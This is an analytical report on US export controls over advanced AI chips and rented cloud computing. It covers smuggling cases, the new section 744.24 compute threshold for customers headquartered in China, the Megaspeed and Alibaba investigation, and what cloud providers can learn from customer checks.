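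McGuire calls the evidence from the hearings a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from another Washington think tank, draws a similar lesson from the Super Micro indictment. The size of the alleged diversions supports that lesson. But Huang did not tell senators how many chips went to Megaspeed, and there seems to be no public count of orders blocked by Nvidia or the server makers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' checks catch most smugglers or hardly any.

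### The sales that never happened

Criminal cases are a biased sample of smugglers' orders. A prosecution usually begins with a completed sale, so it nearly always involves a seller who missed a sign, believed a lie or joined the scheme. When a seller asks a hard question and the buyer disappears, there may be no provable crime. The Georgia case is unusual because investigators recovered messages about two failed orders.

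The number of prosecutions doesn't show how much smuggling sellers stop. Suppose that smugglers place 100 orders, sellers refuse 80 of them, and officials later prosecute 5 of the 20 that go through. The public sees 5 prosecutions, all for orders that sellers failed to stop. It would see the same if sellers refused none of the orders and officials prosecuted 5 of the 100.

Estimates of smuggled volume only partly solve this problem. They might distinguish 20 successful orders from 100, but they don't show how many orders smugglers attempted. A refused buyer may also succeed elsewhere, as Asher Karni did after the French agent asked about the spark gaps. If four other sellers had refused each of the buyers behind the 20 successful orders, sellers would have refused 80 orders, but every one of those buyers would still have gotten chips.

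Deterrence is even harder to observe. Some distributors may have stopped selling to new resellers after BIS published its red flags, and some would-be smugglers may have given up when a server maker asked for an inspection. Honest start-ups may have lost orders for the same reasons. BIS could learn about refusals if sellers had to report them. It could also repeat GAO's undercover purchases with AI chips, using one ordinary buyer and one with several red flags, and compare how sellers treated the two.

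For now, the best indirect evidence may be the price of smuggled chips. Epoch AI reports that they can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker reportedly sold chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price for $103 million, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million. If buyers in China could get controlled chips as easily as anyone else, competition between smugglers should have removed most of that difference. The controls as a whole therefore seem to make the chips harder to obtain, though prices don't show how much of that effect comes from sellers' questions rather than licence rules, customs checks or the fear of prison. A profit of $50 million on one broker's sales can also pay for many websites, certificates and front companies to help evade the controls.

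## What must a company check before renting out computing power?

A Chinese company that wants advanced chips can rent them in another country and send its data to them over a network, instead of buying them at a smuggler's price. Until November 2026, American rules put few limits on such rentals, even though they restricted sales of the same chips to the same company. The difference goes back to a 2009 BIS opinion.

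### Why renting did not count as an export

The EAR control goods, software and technology, but rented computing power is a service. In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the rules applied to cloud computing and grid computing, which spreads a customer's work over many machines. One of its questions was whether a provider had to ask about a customer's nationality. In an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the agency applies its regulations, BIS (2009) answered that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export.

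A foreign engineer could therefore run a simulation on a server in Oregon without the owner needing a licence, because the server stayed in Oregon. The owner might still need a licence to send the engineer controlled software. If the engineer's American colleague used the server to pass on controlled designs, the colleague was responsible for that export. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that BIS's early opinions left the burden of compliance on cloud users rather than providers, and covered only a few situations.

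BIS (2014) restated the finding in an opinion about online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. The question was about software, so BIS had no reason to consider a customer renting thousands of chips. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that under these opinions a provider did not have to police its servers but was responsible for what it knew. An American provider that knew a customer was designing a missile on its machines could still violate the catch-all clause on support by US persons.

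This division worked well enough while the main worry was that controlled software or designs would leave the country. It left a serious gap once BIS began to control chips because of the computing power they provide. From November 2023, a seller needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to the Chinese company, most lawyers saw no licence requirement, even though the Chinese company got the same computing power. BIS still listed both opinions on its website in May 2026.

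### The plan to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify who each customer was and who owned it, and keep details such as payment methods and internet addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the department restrict accounts from particular people or countries, but it did not itself ban rentals to Chinese companies.

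The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports about AI training. The plan to identify customers was based on an older order, which the revocation did not affect, but no final rule seems to have followed.

The AI Diffusion Rule was another attempt to deal with rentals. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), it was also meant to limit China's access to computing power in offshore data centres.

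### Who can know what a model is for?

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it turned to the catch-all clauses already in the regulations. The clauses on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, BIS warned, may apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China, elsewhere in Country Group D:5 or in Macau. The warning covered three activities:

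- shipping advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training;
- putting chips that a provider already has to that use;
- any support by a US person that may assist the training.

A licence requirement applies only if the company knows that the training is for such a customer and that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. A foreign provider may fear this more than the catch-all clauses, because BIS can list a company without proving knowledge, and a listed provider would struggle to buy more chips.

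A provider can often find out who its customer is, but finding out what the customer's model will be used for is much harder. Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 chips for two months to train a language model. The provider knows the company's name, how it pays and how many chips it uses. Power consumption may also show that the customer is training a model, because training keeps all the chips busy together for weeks, while the load from a finished model varies with how much people use it. The provider can estimate how much computation the training takes from the number of chips and hours, but none of this information shows what the model is for.

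Reading the customer's data might not help much either, even if the contract allowed it and the files were unencrypted. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix learns from much the same code as one that finds them for spies.

The model may also have no fixed use while it is in training. A vacuum pump goes to one factory, but a general language model can draft letters for a bank and, with further training, sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. The developer may not know who its customers will be. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them, and some military user probably will.

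It is unclear whether that general likelihood would count as knowledge. If it did, the catch-all clauses would cover nearly every capable model that a Chinese company intended to publish, but they would cover very few if BIS had to show that a particular military use was highly probable when training began. The clauses are easier to apply when the customer is a missile institute or a contract names an intelligence agency as the buyer of the finished model.

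Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advises data centres to adopt a written procedure for deciding when the signs add up to a high probability. The law firm admits that many such judgements will be wrong. A procedure would at least make a provider treat similar customers alike and give it something to show BIS later.

The best-known enforcement cases do not test the theory that training a model can trigger a catch-all clause. The six criminal cases on AI chips concern physical shipments, and Cadence supplied a university that was already on the Entity List. Cadence's settlement is the only penalty that Morgan Lewis describes in its discussion of "high probability" enforcement. This weakly suggests that BIS had brought no case over a rented training run by February 2026. No such case seems to have become public since.

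### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to rentals even if no one knows what a model is for. It controls the chips that the provider rents out and, like the 2009 opinion, does not treat renting as an export. Anyone who exports or reexports the chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide too much computing power to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau.

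A data centre can work through the test in this order:

1. **Identify the chips.** The section covers chips under entry 3A090, computers under 4A090, related servers, and the associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory on its own is outside it. A foreign-made server with a covered American chip inside counts however small the chip's share of its value, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply, as Morrison Foerster explains.
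2. **Find each customer's headquarters.** The provider needs to know where both the customer and its ultimate parent are based. Indirect access counts too, so a provider that sells through a reseller has to consider the reseller's customers.
3. **Set aside commercial recommender systems.** These choose which products or posts to show to a user of an online shop or social network.
4. **Add up the rest.** The provider totals the TPP of the chips to which companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau have access.
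5. **Compare the total with the threshold.** If it is above 12 million, the provider needs a licence.

The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, so they can apply even when the data centre is in Norway or Japan. Some press coverage, such as *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly describes them as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

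The rule applies to what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. A server maker that ships to a Norwegian data centre with only European customers does not break the rule if the data centre signs up a Chinese company a year later. Under the EAR, however, a change of end use within a foreign country is a transfer, even if the chips never leave their racks. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, therefore needs a licence before the new service goes over the threshold, even if they took no part in the original sale.

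"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning, so a provider that avoids asking about a customer's parent company can still be liable. A signed statement from the customer may not be enough if other evidence contradicts it. Morgan Lewis also notes that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them. It suggests the two sides could instead promise to share the accurate information each needs to obey its own laws, without naming any country's rules.

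### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure relies on skipping zeros, a shortcut that TPP excludes. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives each chip a TPP of 15,832, so 757 chips stay below the 12 million threshold and 758 exceed it. Most data centres install these chips in servers of eight, which makes the practical limit 94 servers.

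| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

A customer can do a lot of computing below this threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the computing power of H100s but slower links between chips. A company that rented 757 H800s could do the same amount of computing in about five months. TPP measures a chip's speed, regardless of how long it runs, so if the rule sets no minimum period, renting 758 chips for a day exceeds the threshold but renting 757 for a year does not.

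The section adds together "linked data centers", so providers cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might treat them as linked, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also recommends that the industry comment on the threshold and on how data centers are added together.

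BIS is less clear about how to count several small customers. Its outline of the new control refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, but its summary refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s from one data centre, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they use 12.7 million TPP. A cautious provider would add their computing power together.

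The examples below all involve H100s in a foreign data centre that is serving no other Chinese customers.

| Rental | Licence under § 744.24? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips to a Chinese carmaker | No | 7.9 million TPP |
| 800 chips to the same carmaker | Yes | 12.7 million TPP |
| 400 chips at each of two linked data centres, to the same carmaker | Yes | The two sites count together |
| 2,000 chips to a Chinese online shop, for recommending products | No | Commercial recommender system |
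| 1,000 of those chips, once the shop starts training a chatbot on them | Yes | 15.8 million TPP outside the exception |
| 2,000 chips to a Singaporean reseller that rents 900 of them to a Chinese AI company | Yes, if the provider knows | Indirect access to 14.2 million TPP |
| 5,000 chips to a German university | No | Headquarters outside Group D:5 and Macau |

In most of these examples the provider needs to know only who the customer is and how much it is renting, so it does not have to decide whether the carmaker's model could also steer a military vehicle. The online shop is different because the exception for recommender systems depends on use. BIS made this exception because, in its view, these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that rank products can also train a chatbot, and the provider may find it hard to tell which they are doing. A Chinese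 company with a large shopping or video business therefore has a plausible reason to rent far more than 757 chips, and its provider has to keep checking how the company uses them.

### Licences and the 90-day deadline

A provider above the threshold can apply for a licence, and BIS considers applications case by case. A separate January 2026 rule on chip sales to China gives some idea of what officials may want to see. Under that rule, BIS expects recipients of the chips to screen their customers rigorously and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must list remote users from eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. An application under § 744.24 could reasonably include the same information.

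Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Applying by that date is not enough. If they continue without a licence, they "face future export restrictions".

That is a strange penalty for operating without a licence, since BIS normally imposes fines. One possible explanation is that these data centres have made no new transfer. If they received their chips legally and have served the same Chinese customers ever since, the chips have not been transferred or put to a new use since the rule began, and BIS might struggle to identify a violation. BIS can still cut off their supply of new chips, which a growing data centre could hardly do without.

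### Were earlier rentals legal?

The deadline is easier to understand if earlier rentals were legal, but BIS and the law firms disagree about whether they were. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, states that because of the 2009 and 2014 opinions, American export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would need a licence. The new rule narrows the freedom those opinions created but does not abolish it. Morrison Foerster, however, reports that the text accompanying the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

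The wording of the older headquarters test allows such a dispute. In § 744.23(a)(3), BIS requires a licence for certain chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre operator bought 5,000 chips in 2024 because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them for five years. BIS could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company, whoever owned them. The operator could reply that it bought the chips for its own business, and that the example in the regulation is a Chinese cloud provider abroad, not a Chinese customer of someone else's cloud.

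The data centre has the better argument in most cases. Its reading fits the 2009 opinion, and BIS's press release describes the new rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on shipments, which suggests that the two had differed. BIS also says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, which doesn't imply that those companies were breaking them. But if the Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had the only right to use them, the argument that the data centre bought them for itself would be much weaker.

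The answer affects more than the original sellers. If the export of those 5,000 chips was illegal, General Prohibition Ten could bar anyone who knew about it from repairing the servers, financing the data centre or using the chips. In May 2026, BIS assured bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips, but only if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, so the assurance offers little protection if the rental itself is the alleged violation.

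### The case for and against the new test

BIS calls § 744.24 a "logical extension" of its existing controls, and the comparison with sales supports this. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to buy 800 advanced chips, it makes little sense to let it rent the same chips in Malaysia without one. Companies can also apply the new test, as they can the headquarters test for sales, because providers already know how many chips each customer rents.

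It shares the older test's drawback of covering harmless customers too. BIS can approve a Chinese company that wants 800 chips to improve medical scans and refuse one that works for the army. Its officials may have intelligence about the customer, but they cannot predict what a general model will eventually be used for any better than the provider can.

A customer may also be able to divide its work among data centres. Three unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it 2,100 chips without any data centre exceeding the threshold. This would work well for separate experiments or for running a finished model, but it would not help much with a single large training run, which needs fast connections between the chips.

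Data centres in the United States seem to fall outside § 744.24. Moving a server from California to Virginia is not an export, and the EAR's rule on changes of use applies within foreign countries. If so, a Chinese company could rent 2,000 chips in Virginia without a licence under that section, even though the same rental in Norway would need one. American officials can investigate a data centre more easily at home than abroad, but the 2024 customer-identification proposal would have given them records to use.

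Critics also object to how the government made the rule. The Commerce Department issued it without first asking for comments, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS must interpret terms such as "linked" and decide on the licences, though who drafted a rule does not make it good or bad. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, less than a month before existing providers must have their licences.

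Below the threshold, the older catch-all clauses are still the main protection. A weapons laboratory might need only a small, specialized model, trained on perhaps 50 chips, to predict how a warhead's casing behaves at high temperatures. § 744.24 requires nothing for a rental of that size, and a provider with no reason for suspicion has little cause to ask what the customer is doing.

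## How well have checks on cloud customers worked?

The fullest record of a cloud company's dealings with Chinese customers concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, put them in other companies' data centres in Southeast Asia and rented out the computing power. Its main customer was reportedly Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. American investigators are examining whether some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, which would be illegal without a licence, but renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba was largely lawful until November 2026. A red flag can mean something quite different in each case, though much of the coverage conflates the two.

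### Megaspeed's growth, 2022 to 2024

The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people who say Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang, who later ran Megaspeed, some months before the first American controls on advanced chips in October 2022. If they are right, some Nvidia salespeople knew about Alibaba's interest before Megaspeed existed in its later form.

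Megaspeed entered the business in 2023, after splitting from 7Road, a Chinese video-game company. BIS later listed "7Road International" as one of Megaspeed's aliases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Any supplier that looked into the company's past could have seen two of BIS's 12 original red flags, because Megaspeed had little background in computing and AI chips did not suit its former business. But many cloud companies were new in 2023, and most were not fronts.

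The same year, Alice Huang and her husband pitched the business to investors in Shanghai. Two people who attended told The New York Times that the couple boasted of her relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). If their account is accurate, the investors had heard about a possible conflict of interest that Nvidia's compliance staff may not have known about.

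Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold in 2024 to almost $3 billion, and its revenue went from nothing to more than $294 million, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press (2026). It must have started the year with roughly $33 million in assets, far too little to buy chips on this scale, so a supplier that asked for its accounts would have had to wonder who was paying.

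According to two people who spoke to The New York Times, Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer of a company like Megaspeed, which would use the commitment to raise money and buy chips. Alibaba and its own customers would then use the chips remotely. Lenders could see this arrangement, and suppliers could have asked about it, but none of BIS's published red flags concerns who finances a buyer. The closest is the old red flag about paying cash for a very expensive item.

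The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that monitoring for chip diversion had turned up suspicious activity, but they did not describe it. Suppliers did not have this information. A salesperson who searched the Entity List for Megaspeed in 2024, or even in October 2026, would have found nothing.

### Alibaba's deposits and the 2025 checks

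Reuters obtained internal Megaspeed records that cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and give the best view of the arrangement. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore: $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

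Each of Alibaba's deposits was about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ordered 249 systems with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million, or $3.2 million each. Extra components brought the price to about $3.8 million each. If the systems were comparable, Alibaba's deposits almost covered the full price.

Another pair of entries shows a $445 million Apex agreement involving 2,248 computing modules and a Speedmatrix order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips. This match also suggests that Megaspeed bought the servers to fill Alibaba's order, although it could be a coincidence. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through.

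This matters for the headquarters test, which covers chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. If Alibaba ordered a specific number of machines and put up most of the money, Megaspeed could not easily claim that it had bought them for its own business. No court or agency has publicly decided the point. The deposits might be normal, since providers in this business need commitments before they can borrow.

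In May 2025 BIS published 11 red flags for advanced chips, and at least two fitted Megaspeed. The company had apparently received no advanced chips before October 2022, and it could hardly have confirmed that none of its users had headquarters in China. Anyone at Nvidia or a server maker who asked Megaspeed where its users had their headquarters should have learned about Alibaba or received a false answer. But Megaspeed had already made many of its purchases before BIS published the red flags.

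That same month, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The company says she left in August. The Departments of Commerce and Justice have not said whether the agents counted the chips, saw the customer accounts or found anything wrong.

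The $804 million GB300 order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision. Speedmatrix placed it with Aivres Systems, a server maker in California, so Nvidia would not have been selling to Megaspeed directly. A simple search for "Megaspeed" would also have missed the subsidiary's name, much as the alias CSCC hid Cadence's customer. Nobody has shown that Aivres delivered the systems. If it did, Nvidia's list did not prevent the indirect sale.

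Aivres was itself a reason for caution because it has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US put on the Entity List in 2023. Nvidia could have known about both the ties and the listing. By December 2026, Nvidia was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

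### Why the listing took until November 2026

After the June 2025 check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The first official public account of either was the joint statement of 16 November 2026.

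BIS put Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies on the Entity List a week later, 17 months after its agents had visited. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had happened.

Prosecutors' frequent preference that other agencies avoid alerting a suspect is a weak reason for most of this delay, because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the day agents came to its office. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "commerce has the pen". Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the listing at the White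 House, which the Commerce Department denies.

Senator Pete Ricketts also wants the Commerce Department to explain the delay. Senior House Democrats asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 December, records showing whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. A separate Senate letter of 12 November urged the department to deal with remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

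Personal ties between executives may weaken checks on cloud customers, because compliance staff may find it hard to refuse a company whose boss is close to their own chief executive. An investigation into such a case would need to establish whether the relationship affected how the supplier treated the customer, including whether the chief executive overrode a check.

### What investigators have and have not established

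As of early December 2026, the official record includes an investigation, an on-site check and a listing based on risk. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia appear in the public record. The departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any occurred.

The evidence for smuggling comes mainly from unnamed people. Two told The New York Times that chips meant for data centres of this kind were sometimes smuggled into China. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reports that Alice Huang's rapport with Nvidia's chief executive helped the shipment of chips worth $7.5 billion or more. That total may include sales through companies other than Megaspeed. The internal records do not show any hardware reaching China.

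The evidence for renting is stronger. Five people told The New York Times that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The internal records include a seven-year agreement with a YTL company for 96 megawatts of capacity and computing-service agreements with Apex. They confirm the business arrangement but do not identify the final users or show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely.

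Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In its 12 November statement, it promised to cooperate with American authorities and said it had hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Nvidia has described its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial activity, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), and says it is cooperating with Congress.

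A census would help settle the smuggling question, provided someone independent confirms that the servers are real. In the Super Micro case, they were allegedly replicas. But even an accurate census of chips in Johor would not show who had been using them.

Singapore is also investigating. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that he did not want companies to use the country to get around American controls. Singapore has a practical reason to help, because BIS warned in its November rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

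The red flags did reveal something about Megaspeed, but its rental business had an awkward but mostly legal explanation. A diligent supplier could have asked where a young company got billions of dollars, learned that Alibaba was paying in advance for computing in Malaysia, and obtained a lawyer's opinion that this was allowed. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this kind of access a loophole. Customer checks could not have closed it before the rule changed.

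### Universities, suitcases and an Indonesian phone company

Other cases of rented access are similar but smaller. In August 2024 Reuters reported, based on more than 50 Chinese tender documents, that at least 11 organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services as a cloud provider and reached it through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an account with access to A100 and H100 chips. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that would pay for eight chips for about a month.

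Another of the organisations was Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou that Alibaba co-founded. It planned to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's services because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba, but told Reuters that it had not gone ahead. The New York Times later reported that the lab had strong ties to China's military and that its researchers had worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. Alibaba has called the military allegations groundless. The newspaper could not determine whether the lab had used any of Megaspeed's chips.

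Amazon said it complied with American trade laws. The tenders do not show whether it knew who the intermediaries were buying for. It could have found out in some cases, since the universities had published their purchases, but a provider with millions of accounts is unlikely to read Chinese procurement notices for a $28,000 customer. The amounts were also far too small for the new rule to require a licence.

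In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a larger rental in which the provider apparently knew much more. That March, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and the engineers used the data on the drives to train a model. The company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As checks on such customers became stricter, the data centre asked it to rent through a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

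The data centre did nearly the opposite of a customer check. It knew its customer was Chinese and asked for paperwork that made the connection harder for others to see. A chip supplier that later reviewed the customer list would have found a local company. If each server held eight H100s, the rented servers totalled about 38 million TPP, three times the threshold in section 744.24.

In the third case, the provider knew who its customer was. In November 2025 the Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The supplier was Aivres, which also sold servers to Megaspeed. INF Tech said that it did no military research. The rental appears to have been lawful at the time, but at 36,000 TPP per chip, the same arrangement would now be almost seven times the threshold and need a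 licence.

### How much computing do Chinese companies rent abroad?

There is no reliable total for remote use of AI chips. Customs officers record servers that cross a border, but nobody records remote logins, and cloud providers rarely disclose who their customers are. The figures for Megaspeed give some idea of one provider's size, although several are easy to misread.

The largest figure is $13.3 billion, the total value of the 110 contract approvals. This total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure sales. About $300 million of it is for cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed's actual purchases are estimated to be much lower. It has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion.

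The listed orders from Aivres are a partial check on that figure. They include about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips, plus the 249 GB300 systems. At eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 system, which fits their prices, the orders total about 70,000 chips. The figure of 136,000 is therefore plausible if Megaspeed had other suppliers of similar size and received most of what it ordered.

Alibaba may not have been using all of these chips. The most useful evidence of how much it used is a set of monthly agreements with Apex from late 2024, worth about $14 million to $16 million each. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each agreement would cover about 10,000 chips running all month. If those chips were H100s, together they would provide almost 160 million TPP, 13 times the new threshold.

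The plans for 2026 were larger. A $1.1 billion supplement to the agreement was to add 44,820 petaflops by 28 February, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If that figure is for operations on 8-bit numbers, the addition would be about 360 million TPP, or 30 times the threshold. Even if it is for 4-bit operations and assumes that the chips skip zeros, the addition would be more than seven times the threshold.

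Alibaba also dealt with other providers. Reuters reported that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing in Southeast Asia. At the same assumed price, that would be enough to rent 80,000 chips for three years. Some of the money was refundable deposits, so the payments may have bought less computing than this, but they came from only one Chinese company.

These numbers also affect Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, which draws heavily on reporting about Megaspeed. Each chip that investigators find running in Johor rather than China should lower that estimate and add to the computing available for rent, so the total available to Chinese companies might barely change. A chip's location matters less for a policy meant to limit what those companies can train than it does for a criminal case.

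### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider has some advantages over a seller of goods, who usually doesn't know what happens to a server after delivery. The provider supplies the service every day, bills the customer regularly, and can end the service within minutes. It can also see the customer's registered owners, who pays, and how much computing the customer uses. Each of these is useful but has a gap that the cases illustrate.

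| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A Chinese parent, as with Apex and Alibaba | A local company with local directors, like the one in Malaysia |
| Payment | A large deposit, or money from someone other than the customer | A reseller that pays from its own account |
| Volume of computing | How many chips the customer uses, and for how long | A customer that divides its work among several providers |
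| Pattern of use | A long training run | What the model is for |
| Contract changes | A new customer or a larger order | A new user behind the same reseller |

Volume is the hardest of these to fake. A customer can invent a website or appoint local directors, but training a large model takes many chips running for a long time, and the provider has to measure that use to charge for it. For large rentals, the source of payment is also informative. A new Malaysian company that can pay for 300 servers must get the money from somewhere, and a provider that traces it may find the real customer even if the share register is misleading.

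Small rentals give a provider much less information for judging a customer. A university that spends $28,000 through an intermediary looks like thousands of other accounts, and investigating it thoroughly could cost more than the sale earns. Automated checks can match names and addresses against the Entity List, but the intermediary's name will not be on it.

Resellers create the most serious gap, because they separate the company that signs the contract from the people who log in. The provider could require a reseller to name its customers and could ask for their account records. But the reseller may regard its customer list as a trade secret. Its customers can also change every day, so the provider can learn little from a check about who will be using the chips months later.

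A cloud provider may also not want to know who is using its servers. Alibaba was reportedly both Megaspeed's main customer and its backer, so Megaspeed could not have refused it without giving up most of its business. Chip suppliers are more independent of the final customer, but they normally rely on what the cloud provider tells them. An outside inspector can visit the data centre and confirm that the servers are there, but would need billing records, account names and network logs to find out who is using them. If one of the provider's customers was a reseller, even those records would not identify the reseller's own customers.

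Alibaba is both a customer and a cloud provider. If Megaspeed had correctly recorded that Apex belonged to Alibaba, checked its payments and measured every chip-hour, it would still have known only that Alibaba was using the chips. Alibaba could have been training its own models, serving an online shop or renting the computing power to a laboratory such as Zhejiang Lab. Only Alibaba would have had records showing which, and an American investigator would probably have had to ask for them in China.

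## Would fixed rules work better than sellers' judgement?

Even with perfect customer records, Megaspeed would not have known what Alibaba was computing. Some rules don't leave such judgements to the seller. A government can treat a chip as controlled until someone shows otherwise, require a licence for every sale to certain countries, approve data centres in advance, or check electronically where chips are. Under most of these rules, someone still has to judge the buyer, often with no better evidence than the seller had.

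### Presuming that a chip is controlled

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest contract chipmaker, stopped supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei in September 2020 because of American controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a TSMC chip inside. Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

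BIS first reacted with an "is informed" notice. According to Reuters, the agency told TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending certain advanced chips to Chinese AI customers. The notice dealt with one foundry, but the law firm WilmerHale notes in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) that foundries in general had trouble working out which control-list entry applied to the chips they were making.

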